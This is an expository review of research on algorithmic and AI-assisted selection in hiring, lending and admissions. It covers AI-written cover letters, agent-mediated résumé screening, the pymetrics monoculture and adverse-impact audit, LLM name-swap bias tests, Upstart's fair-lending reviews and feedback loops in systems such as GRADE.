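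Employers replaced the lost signal by giving 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the platform, when deciding whom to contact. Newcomers have no reviews and can't earn any until someone hires them. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's data had never been hired on the platform. AI writing can therefore worsen the selective labels problem even when people make the hiring decisions.

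Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion, bids or wages in the five months after the launch. This is consistent with the simulated fall in wages, because workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, while the simulation removed the signal from all of them. The two papers study the same website, so their agreement about tailoring is weak evidence about other labour markets.

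Experiments on other applications suggest similar but smaller effects. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad et al., 2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations, because they mostly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly. Columbia Business School summarises experiments by Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones.

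### Language models on both sides

A language model may also read the application, and another could answer its questions on the applicant's behalf. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) tested such an exchange on 600 pairs of job postings and invented résumés, divided equally among strong, borderline and weak matches. In the simpler procedure, one model read both documents and scored the match once. In the two-agent procedure, one model received only the résumé and answered for the applicant, while another received only the posting and asked the questions. A typical exchange took eight model calls.

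An exchange between two agents let more borderline applicants through to human review than a single reading did. The share rose from 4.5% to 26.2% when GPT-5.5 played both roles, and from 6.5% to 16.1% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. GPT-5.5's agents also rejected six strong applicants whom a single reading had passed, so the exchange was not simply more lenient.

Gao and Jiang then lowered the cutoff for the single reading until it passed about as many borderline applicants as the two agents did. With GPT-5.5, 43 applicants passed all three runs of the single reading and 36 passed all three runs of the exchange, but only 24 passed all six. An employer that adopted the exchange would therefore collect outcomes for a different set of people, even if no applicant changed what they wrote.

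Some of these differences were unstable. Across both models, 34 of the 36 applicants whom both procedures had consistently passed also passed three new runs of the exchange, compared with 11 of the 20 whom only the exchange had consistently passed. This inconsistency could help a later model, much as moody recruiters did in Cowgill's theory. But it also means that whether an applicant gets an interview may depend on the run she happened to be given. Because the test had no real applicants or job outcomes, it can't show which procedure finds better workers.

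The experiment also can't establish whether models prefer text they wrote themselves, because GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the résumés, a problem that Gao and Jiang acknowledge. In its first single reading, GPT-5.5 passed 200 of the 600, slightly fewer than the 204 that Opus 4.7 passed, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But GPT-5.5 might be a stricter judge, which would hide a preference for its own writing. A proper test would have each model compare versions of the same résumé written by itself, by another model and by a person, with the facts unchanged. If models did favour their own text, applicants could gain an advantage by guessing which model an employer used and writing with it, and those who wrote their own résumés would be at a disadvantage.

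### Real applicants and the theory's applicants

Participants in Kenya raised the ordinary rule's error far less than optimal gaming would have. The researchers' model, fitted to the same population, predicted that disclosing the rule would raise its error to $7.78, about double the error without gaming. The actual error was $4.64. Some participants may not have known how to respond, since focus groups had struggled with decimals and complicated formulas. The rule designed to account for gaming still beat the ordinary one, even though its model overestimated the gaming. This is encouraging for lenders, because theory offers no useful general guarantee when the model is wrong about how hard it is for people to change their behaviour.

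On Freelancer.com, however, employers gave less weight to tailoring in cover letters within a month of the tool's launch. Employers who had hired in the same field shortly before the launch reduced the weight by 51%, compared with 29% for the others. A model fitted to old records has no comparable way to detect that letters have changed, so one that is retrained once a year could go on rewarding tailoring for most of that year.

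The evidence on inequality is mixed. In Kenya, the gap in gaming ability between the 90th and 10th percentiles was about as large as the gap between the two groups in the college test example, but the researchers did not find that it closely followed any social group. Unlike coaching, AI writing tools help weak writers most. Workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much from access to Freelancer.com's tool. Such a tool narrows the gap in gaming ability, but skilled workers lose a way to stand out, and newcomers suffer if employers rely on reputation instead.

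None of these experiments gave people much opportunity to improve. People can't raise their incomes through a week of phone use or become better programmers by writing a better letter. To test whether a selection rule can lead people to study or pay off debts, researchers would have to follow applicants for months or years, including those the institution rejects, and measure what they achieve.

Employers could also make gaming harder by judging applicants on a sample of their work instead of on what they write in their applications. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Like a micro-loan or an internship, this would produce outcome data on people without a reputation. A freelancer could use AI for the trial task, but if she could also use it for the rest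 of the job, her results would still be a fair guide to what the employer would get.

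## Audits of hiring systems in use

Many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors, so an applicant may face closely related models at one company after another. No single employer can see this pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) could look for it because one vendor, pymetrics, gave the researchers its records. These cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor could ask the researchers to leave out confidential company information, but it could not veto their findings.

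In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues checked a vendor's recommendations for racial gaps and for systemic rejection, where an applicant is rejected from every position she applied for.

### How pymetrics built its models

pymetrics did not screen résumés. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics asked at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role to play the same games. Their results served as the positive examples, and the results of random people in pymetrics's database served as the negative ones. The model learned to tell the two sets apart and gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1.

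Under the standard rule, the system recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The rest had little chance, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count "not recommended" as a rejection, although they did not see the employers' final decisions.

The label here is whether someone already holds the job. Some of the random players would surely have done the job well, but the model treats all of them as negative examples.

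pymetrics also stored each person's results and reused them for any application within 330 days. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. An applicant who played badly because of a noisy room would take that result to every pymetrics employer for most of a year.

### Pooled rates and single jobs

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, above 0.8, the level below which US guidance treats a gap as a warning sign. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results.

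US guidance applies the test to each job separately, because pooling jobs can hide a large gap in one of them. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each for a finance job. It recommends 70 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse job, but 35 Black and 56 white applicants for the finance job. Across both jobs, it recommends 52.5% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91. For the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.63. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, uses a similar example.

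Bommasani and colleagues flagged a position if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions flagged | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
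| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that had enough race data to test. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which requires stronger evidence for each position and aims to keep false alarms to 5% of those flagged. Without this correction, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants, or 17.6%. They point out that a regulator choosing which employers to investigate might find the longer list just as useful.

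Flagged positions drew far more than their share of applications. This is partly because the test can more easily distinguish a gap of a given size from chance when more people apply. A position with 40 Black applicants could have an equally low ratio and not be flagged.

About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one flagged position. Stanford HAI's summary gives 26%, which is the share of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward, 11,500 of them from Black applicants.

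The gaps varied by occupation. After the correction, 17% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. Gaps between men and women were rare.

These models never received an applicant's name, race or sex. Bana suggests in Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the research team, that the way people play the games acts as a proxy for race. She adds that the employees used as positive examples were probably not very diverse. The researchers could not observe this, and they have no causal evidence for either explanation.

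A low ratio can start an investigation, but it does not establish that an employer broke the law. The investigation would then consider whether a less discriminatory method could have met the same business need. Many of these jobs were outside the United States, and the most common city in the data was London, so the American threshold is often only a point of comparison.

### Applicants with no recorded race

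About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Some declined to answer, but employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers did not guess the missing answers, and they tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the problem, because they could not count affected applicants who did not give their race and could not test positions with too little data. This is a good argument about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction. If employers that allowed applicants to be asked their race were also more careful about discrimination, the problem might be worse at the untested positions. If Black applicants who played well were less willing to give their race, the gaps at the tested positions would look larger than they were.

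*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal pymetrics study that compared the company's records with those of four employers. People in all demographic groups disclosed their race and sex more readily to pymetrics than to the employers, which offers some reassurance about who answers pymetrics's demographic questions. The comparison can't show what happened at employers that did not let pymetrics ask.

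### Rejected everywhere

Most people in the data (84%) applied to only one pymetrics position. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or about 21 people, received none.

Some people would be rejected everywhere even if employers decided independently. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues multiply the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. If the rates for three positions are 40%, 50% and 60%, then under independent decisions 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of the people who applied to all three would be rejected every time. The researchers average these figures over everyone who made the same number of applications to get the independence baseline.

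The actual rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. If ten positions each rejected half their applicants independently, about 1 person in 1,000 would be rejected from all ten, which is less than one of the 522.

Employers shared 42 of the models, so anyone who applied to two positions that used the same model got the same score twice. Very few people did, and this caused only a small part of the excess. Most of it came from different models that scored the same game results in similar ways.

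The researchers then applied the same test to an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Those companies used a mixture of human and automated screening. Among invented applicants with four applications, 29% got no callback, compared with a baseline of 33%, and the differences from the baseline across all numbers of applications were no larger than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

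### What the baseline leaves out

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing to each employer. Real applicants differ, and those differences alone can raise systemic rejection above the baseline. The table compares two groups of applicants. In both, employers decide independently and the average rejection rate is 40%. Everyone in the first group has the same chance of rejection. In the second, one person in five has an 80% chance at any position and the others have a 30% chance.

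| Number of applications | Rejected from all, identical applicants | Rejected from all, varied applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.1% |

Even without a shared vendor, the varied applicants produce a pattern much like the one at pymetrics. An experiment with equally appealing résumés removes most of the variation among applicants, so its results should be close to the baseline regardless of how employers screen. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants to employers that use unrelated screening methods.

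*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much excess agreement a researcher finds between AI models depends on what she assumes independent models would do. When its analysis accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared. An equivalent analysis of hiring would account for some applicants being harder to place than others.

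The number of applications may also depend on earlier results. Someone who gets a job usually stops applying, so people with ten applications may include an unusually large number who were repeatedly rejected. The observed rates would then exceed the baseline partly because rejected applicants kept applying.

A simulation avoids that last problem. The pymetrics models always give the same score to the same game results, so the company could calculate how applicants would have scored for positions they never applied for. It did this for a random sample, producing results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models, or 11%.

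Nobody applies for every kind of job, so Bommasani and colleagues also limited each applicant to models that had scored someone who was also scored by one of her own models. This gave applicants an average of 145 models each, compared with the 1.23 that had actually scored them. The researchers then drew models at random from each applicant's set. The share of applicants rejected by every model drawn fell below 0.1% after 25 draws, compared with 10 under the baseline.

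This is better evidence that the models' decisions overlap, but it still does not separate that overlap from differences between applicants. The figure of 25 is also an average across all applicants. A person whom only 11% of models would recommend still has about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 if those models are drawn from the full set. A recommendation only means that a recruiter sees the application, so the number needed for an interview would be higher.

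### Shared error or poor fit

People rejected everywhere might be poor candidates for the jobs they chose, or the models might all make the same mistake about them. The data contain no measure of job performance, and Bommasani and colleagues could not check how well the games predict it. The simulation suggests that few people were a poor match for every job by the models' own standards, but those rejected everywhere could have applied only to jobs that did not suit them.

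When employers reuse an applicant's game results, one error can lead several of them to reject her. Suppose a capable applicant would clear a model's cutoff on 70% of days. If four employers used that model and she played again for each, her chance of being rejected by all four would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If all four used the same stored result, it would be 30%. Employers using different models would agree less often, but models that gave similar weight to the same games would still repeat part of the error.

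Researchers could estimate how much of the clustering comes from chance in a single session by comparing the results of people who applied again after 330 days and replayed the games. If the second result often reversed the first, chance would explain a good part of the clustering. If the results barely changed, the games would be measuring something stable about each person. Testing whether that trait affects job performance would require hiring some of the people the models rejected.

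### Who loses when employers share a vendor

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the idea that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whatever software the employers use, though sharing an algorithm changes which ten. A company whose first choice has gone elsewhere can hire the next person on its list, even if every company has the same list. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that getting past a screening stage is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

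pymetrics used a cutoff instead of a ranking, but a similar limit applies. If each position recommends a fixed share of its applicants, a rise in the number of people with no recommendation means that others have more than one, and nobody can take four full-time jobs. The 4% is therefore a measure of how many people never got past pymetrics's screen, and it can't be read as a rate of unemployment. Many of them presumably also applied to employers that did not use pymetrics.

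The burden may still fall unevenly. In the model from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), sending many applications helps people much more when companies use different algorithms. When they share one, some people are more likely to get their first choice but less likely to get any job.

Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about information more convincing. Different algorithms make different mistakes, so one company may hire a good candidate whom another underrated. Companies that share a single algorithm lose that variety, and the algorithm tends to favour kinds of candidate it has plenty of data on over those it has little data on. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Kleinberg and Raghavan, shows that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of hiring decisions under conditions that many standard models satisfy. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a vendor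 could combine several algorithms into one that does at least as well as using them separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

For training data, the information objection matters most. When employers' errors differ, someone rejected by one company may be hired by another, and her work there shows that the first was wrong. But if they all make the same error, no employer sees her work, and the vendor they share has no outcome it can use to correct its models. Hedden and Raghavan point out, however, that discrimination may be easier to detect when every decision comes from one algorithm. The pymetrics study, for example, could examine 156 employers using only one company's records.

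### The audit that pymetrics passed

Five years before these results, pymetrics had passed an outside audit. Wilson and colleagues examined its code in the summer of 2020, along with records of how its staff had built models for seven clients. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University and paid in full before seeing the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the university team kept control of the methods and results.

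Wilson and colleagues audited whether pymetrics's software did what the company claimed. They found that the software tested each model against the 0.8 threshold correctly and did not use race or sex to make predictions. They also tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the data on current employees, and failed. One weakness was that a staff member could technically have released a model without testing it. pymetrics guarded against this with a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

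Both audits can be right, because the people pymetrics tested a model on could be quite different from those who later applied for a particular job. Before release, the company tested each model on a "bias group" of past players of its games, typically more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each racial group. A model might recommend 50% of Black and 60% of white players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.83, but 42% and 58% of the real applicants, a ratio of 0.72. Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias group might not represent future applicants. They did not audit the company's checks on models already in use, or whether the games predict performance.

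In Smith's interview, Bana attributes the difference from earlier research mainly to pooling. Pooling explains pymetrics's published averages, but the 2020 audit examined a test that the company ran on each model separately. For the audit, the important difference is that the test used a test population rather than real applicants.

### Language models in the laboratory

The pymetrics records end in 2022, and many newer screening tools use language models to read résumés. Researchers can test these models without a vendor's help by sending them résumés for invented candidates.

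In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, and asked whether to call each one. Every model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women. The results differ sharply between generations, but the study tested only one older model.

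Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Hiding the comparison among candidates of varying quality cut that figure to 2%, and there was still no clear racial gap. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any measured demographic difference.

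*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés affected which one they chose.

A fourth audit, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), found much larger effects. Six models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive language, and gave non-white candidates lower scores when it contained coded hints of exclusion. But the prompts explicitly stated each candidate's group, and a further test identified this as the main cause. The results therefore do not contradict the audits that used names, which are a weaker cue and closer to what a real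 résumé contains.

All of these tests can miss the kind of gap that Bommasani and colleagues found. Changing only a name shows whether a model treats otherwise identical candidates differently, whereas an impact ratio compares the success rates of real groups of applicants, whose schools, jobs and ways of writing may differ on average. The pymetrics models never received names, so they would have passed any such test, yet they had adverse impact against Black applicants for 82 positions. A language model that ignored names could also have adverse impact if it rewarded a qualification that fewer Black applicants had. An employer's instructions, cutoff and mix of applicants could also change the result, and Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their findings do not certify any system in use.

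### Current employees as training data

pymetrics's method makes a feedback loop possible. The model favours applicants who play like current employees, some of those applicants get jobs, and the employer may later choose them as examples for the next model.

Whether this would make a workforce more uniform depends on how strongly the model favours people who resemble current employees. Suppose 70% of current employees and 50% of applicants play a game cautiously, and caution doesn't affect how well people do the job. If the model recommends 80% of cautious applicants and 20% of bold ones, and recruiters choose at random from those recommended, 80% of new hires will be cautious. A model trained on them would probably favour caution even more. If the first model instead recommends 60% of cautious applicants and 40% of bold ones, 60% of new hires will be cautious and the imbalance will shrink.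 As in the theory of repeated retraining, the outcome depends on whether each round increases or reduces the previous difference.

The negative examples could strengthen the feedback loop. pymetrics drew them from its database of people who had played its games, including earlier applicants. An applicant rejected by one model could therefore be used to train the next as an example of a poor match, even though nobody had seen her do the job.

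The study does not show that any of this happened. Bommasani and colleagues observed applications and recommendations, but they did not trace how one version of a model affected the next, and they had no data on how the people hired performed. Laboratory audits can't detect a feedback loop either, because they test a fixed model. Wilson and colleagues report pymetrics's claim that it withdrew models that failed its checks on real applicants and trained replacements with the updated data. This would be retraining in response to a model's own results, but their audit did not cover it.

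In the interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the first stage. If a position had 2,400 applicants and the model would reject about 1,000 of them, letting 5% of those through would give recruiters 50 more people to consider. To detect a loop, the employer would also have to record which model screened each employee and whether that employee's game results helped train the next model.

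## Records of lending and admissions systems in use

Pymetrics had no record of how the applicants it turned away later did at work. Lenders can sometimes find out more, because people refused by one lender often borrow from another, and credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit reports, record whether they repay. A refusal can also affect later applications, since someone who has borrowed little has a short credit history for the next lender to judge.

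### Why thin credit files matter

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied how well credit scores predict default for different groups of US mortgage applicants. They used reports from the credit bureau TransUnion on 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017. They inferred from names and addresses whether an applicant belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and counted the 25% with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

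To deal with selective labels, they looked at how rejected applicants handled their other debts. They counted an applicant as a defaulter if she fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. Nearly all the rejected applicants had at least one of these debts. Among people who did get a mortgage, default on other debts was closely correlated with default on the mortgage, so the substitute label is reasonable, though it measures repayment of a different kind of loan.

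The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, but the gap did not narrow noticeably when they fitted a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight. The main problem was that some credit files contained little information. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Short histories, past defaults and a lack of variety in loan types together explained about half of the gap in accuracy. Most of the rest came from people who had never defaulted. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less steady.

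Here the lender may have many borrowers from a group but know too little about each one, whereas the bank in the ten-loan example had too few borrowers from the group.

A good borrower suffers when her score is noisy, because a sensible lender gives it less weight and relies more on the average for people like her:

estimate = w × (quality her score indicates) + (1 − w) × (group average)

Suppose the group average is 50, the lender accepts anyone it estimates at 60 or above, and two applicants have scores that indicate 70. The first has a long file, and the weight w on her own score is 0.8, so the lender estimates her at 66 and approves the loan. The second has a thin file and a w of 0.4, so the lender estimates her at 58 and refuses her.

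Blattner and Nelson estimated a fuller version of this model, which also needed the default rate of borrowers who only just qualified. They worked out that rate from the timing of regulators' examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in those areas just before an examination, so the extra loans show how borderline applicants repay. Li and colleagues used lenient recruiters' extra interviews in a similar way. Among borrowers who only just qualified, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted, so there was no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

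In a simulation where scores were equally precise for everyone, approval rates for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from accepting people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted. Approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also exposed bad risks that lenders had been accepting. The low-income estimate is less certain because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

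The simulation left everyone's underlying risk of default unchanged, so it isolates the value of information but does not show how to produce that information. In another simulation, lenders used only credit scores, and the gap in mistaken rejections grew. A lender that automates by dropping its other sources of information could therefore widen that gap.

### Whether refusals keep files thin

A refused applicant may add no repayments to her file, so her score stays noisy and the next lender has the same reason to refuse her. Blattner and Nelson call this possibility "credit score hysteresis". Their results make it plausible, but they did not test whether a refusal left people with thinner files later. The basic delayed-impact model also leaves out this effect. A mortgage refusal doesn't necessarily stop a file from growing, since most applicants have a credit card that keeps generating data.

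Researchers might be able to use the timing of the examinations to measure the missing step. They could compare people who applied to a bank shortly before an examination with similar people who applied at other times. If the first group had fuller files and more accurate scores several years later, the extra loans would be the likely reason.

According to *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (2025), the gap between the average credit scores of white and Black Americans is nearly as large at age 60 (92 points) as at age 30 (97 points). If the effects of refusals kept compounding, the gap would probably widen with age. A steady gap could still come from refusals that preserve an early disadvantage, or from lasting differences in income or wealth.

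### The reviews of Upstart's model

Outside reviewers have examined the lender Upstart's model unusually closely. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could lead to discrimination. The groups and the company agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) gives the most detailed account of the tests.

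The reviewers could compare outcomes for different groups, retrain versions of the model and examine its inputs. They found no good evidence that any single input stood in for race, national origin, sex or age, but their method could not test combinations of inputs that the model forms internally. Approval rates did differ, and the impact ratio for Black applicants was below the reviewers' threshold of 0.90 in each of the three quarters they report between early 2021 and early 2022.

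They then searched for models that would narrow the difference without making predictions much less accurate. Two of the candidates show the trade-off, with errors given in points on Upstart's confidential measure.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Improves to at least 0.90 |
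| Applicants who take up a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit figures are calculated as if Upstart's existing predictions were correct, which favours the existing model. Suppose an alternative model would accept 100 people whom the existing model would reject. If the existing model predicts a 30% risk of default for each of them and the true risk is 15%, the calculation counts 30 expected defaults for the alternative instead of 15.

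Relman Colfax recognised that Upstart's model and the alternatives had all learned only from loans that Upstart had approved and borrowers had accepted. The reviewers considered correcting for this impractical because they could not realistically simulate loans that Upstart never made. Random approvals like Monedo's would have provided the missing outcomes. Bureau records of the rejected applicants' other debts, which Blattner and Nelson used, might have provided a partial check at much lower cost.

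The reviewers and Upstart disagreed about when a fairer model is accurate enough. The reviewers estimated how much the existing model's average error would vary from one set of loans to another, and would accept an alternative whose average fell within that range. Upstart compares the two models on the same loans. If the existing model's error is 480, 500 and 520 on three sets of loans and an alternative's is 485, 505 and 525, the alternative's average of 505 is well within the existing model's range, but its error is higher on every set. Upstart counts that as a real loss of accuracy. In the last review, Relman Colfax (2024) replied that such a loss may be too small to matter in practice, and that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model.

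One test supports the reviewers. An alternative model that was 8.9 points worse on loans from 2014 to 2018 was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the reviewers had used later data to decide which inputs to remove from the model, which may have improved its result on the 2019 loans. Upstart kept its own standard, although it adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including better testing for disparities before every model update.

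Upstart told National Mortgage News that lower approval rates for Black applicants were an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores. Blattner and Nelson's results give that explanation some support, but Model 2 suggests that the choice of model matters too.

The reviews describe how Upstart retrains its model but do not measure the effects of retraining, including how one model's refusals affect the accuracy of the next. When Upstart considers an update, it refits the existing model on the newest data, trains a candidate on the same data, and generally switches if the candidate predicts significantly better. The comparison uses only loans that Upstart has already made. Upstart replaced its model this way before the reviewers had finished testing it, so they never formally recommended Model 2. Comparing approval ratios from different quarters would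 not isolate the effects of retraining, because the mix of applicants could have changed as well as the model.

### GRADE and the committee it imitated

From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE to help select PhD students. The system, described in *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013), learned from the admissions committee's decisions about 1,467 applications from the previous four years rather than from students' results. It gave each new applicant a score from 0 to 5, in the style of a human reviewer.

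The department had 588 applicants in 2013. Reviewers had to read in full only the 148 applications in the middle of GRADE's ranking. They could quickly check the 27 at the top and the 413 at the bottom, and if they agreed with GRADE's score, they could use it instead of entering their own. Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that the new process took 145 hours of reviewers' time, compared with 549 under the old one.

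Waters and Miikkulainen expected the admissions system GRADE to improve as each year's decisions added to its training data. But the committee had seen GRADE's scores when it made those decisions, so the scores could influence the next model. One of the most heavily weighted features was a rating of the applicant's last university, based partly on how often the committee had admitted people from it. Suppose the system starts by treating every university as if it had 1 admission from 10 applications. If the committee rejects 10 applicants from a little-known university, the estimated admission rate falls from 10% to 1 in 20, or 5%. If GRADE's low scores then encourage the committee to reject 10 more, it falls to 1 in 30. Waters and Miikkulainen report only one season of full use, which is too short to tell whether this happened.

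GRADE's accuracy is also hard to judge. It predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but a rule that rejected everyone would have been correct 84.4% of the time. The committee could see the predictions, so even part of that small advantage may come from GRADE's influence on the decisions.

Waters and Miikkulainen also tried adding gender, ethnicity and national origin to the model, which gave these features no weight. They concluded that the committee decided on academic merit. That conclusion does not follow, because their method deliberately keeps only a few features and can drop one whose information the others already supply. An applicant's university, for example, may carry some information about her ethnicity or nationality.

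According to Texas Standard, the department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 and disclosed this in a tweet replying to criticism of admissions algorithms. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that the announcement came while GRADE's creators were giving a talk about it. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that the department should never have used it, citing diversity and fairness. The department had already stopped using GRADE before the Twitter exchange, so the timing does not establish whether these objections, often taken as the reason, led to its decision.

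### Decisions and outcomes as labels

The choice of label can reverse what a model learns. For example, a department might receive 100 applications from well-known universities and 100 from little-known ones, and hold applicants from the little-known universities to a stricter standard.

| | Well-known universities | Little-known universities |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 30 | 10 |
| Completed the degree | 24 | 9 |
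| Rate learned from decisions | 30% | 10% |
| Rate learned from outcomes | 80% | 90% |

A model trained on decisions would copy the stricter standard, while one trained on degree completion would favour applicants from little-known universities. The second model could easily favour them too much, because it has results only for the ten the committee chose with particular care, and the other 90 might have done worse.

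Retraining also works differently with the two kinds of label. If a committee came to follow a decision-trained model exactly, every new label would match the model's prediction. The model would be performatively stable and appear perfectly accurate, even if the committee was rejecting the best students. With outcome labels, an admitted student who fails or excels can still show that the model's prediction was wrong.

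### AI readers in 2025 and 2026

Experts told Fortune (2025) that some colleges have been quietly adding AI to their evaluation of applications, while others advertise it. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions offices using AI to read essays and review transcripts, and names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology among the schools adopting it.

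Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, when two people scored each essay. From the following cycle, it replaced one of the two readers with a large language model (Virginia Tech, 2025). If the human and AI scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. Under the old system, an extra reader stepped in only when the two human scores differed by more than four points. Admissions staff still make every final decision.

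Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the model as a check on the human reader's score and state that the university's researchers trained it and tested it for accuracy and fairness. They do not identify the training data. If the model learned from readers' past scores, it imitates people as GRADE did, but the process is safer in one respect because a person scores every essay, whereas GRADE's score could stand without a human score. The human scores would be useful for retraining as long as readers gave them before seeing the AI's.

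### A prediction that was meant to be wrong

Wisconsin's public schools provide a rare measurement of whether a prediction changed the outcome it predicted. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate the pupil's risk of not graduating. The system concerned support for enrolled pupils, not admission. Twice a year, schools received a list with each pupil marked green, yellow or red, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

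*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data. Pupils just on either side of a risk cutoff are much alike except for the label, so a difference in their graduation rates is evidence that the label had an effect. The paper found that the system may have raised graduation rates by a few percent but could not rule out that it had no effect, so the evidence of feedback is weaker than the jump in graduation rates at the cutoff suggests by itself.

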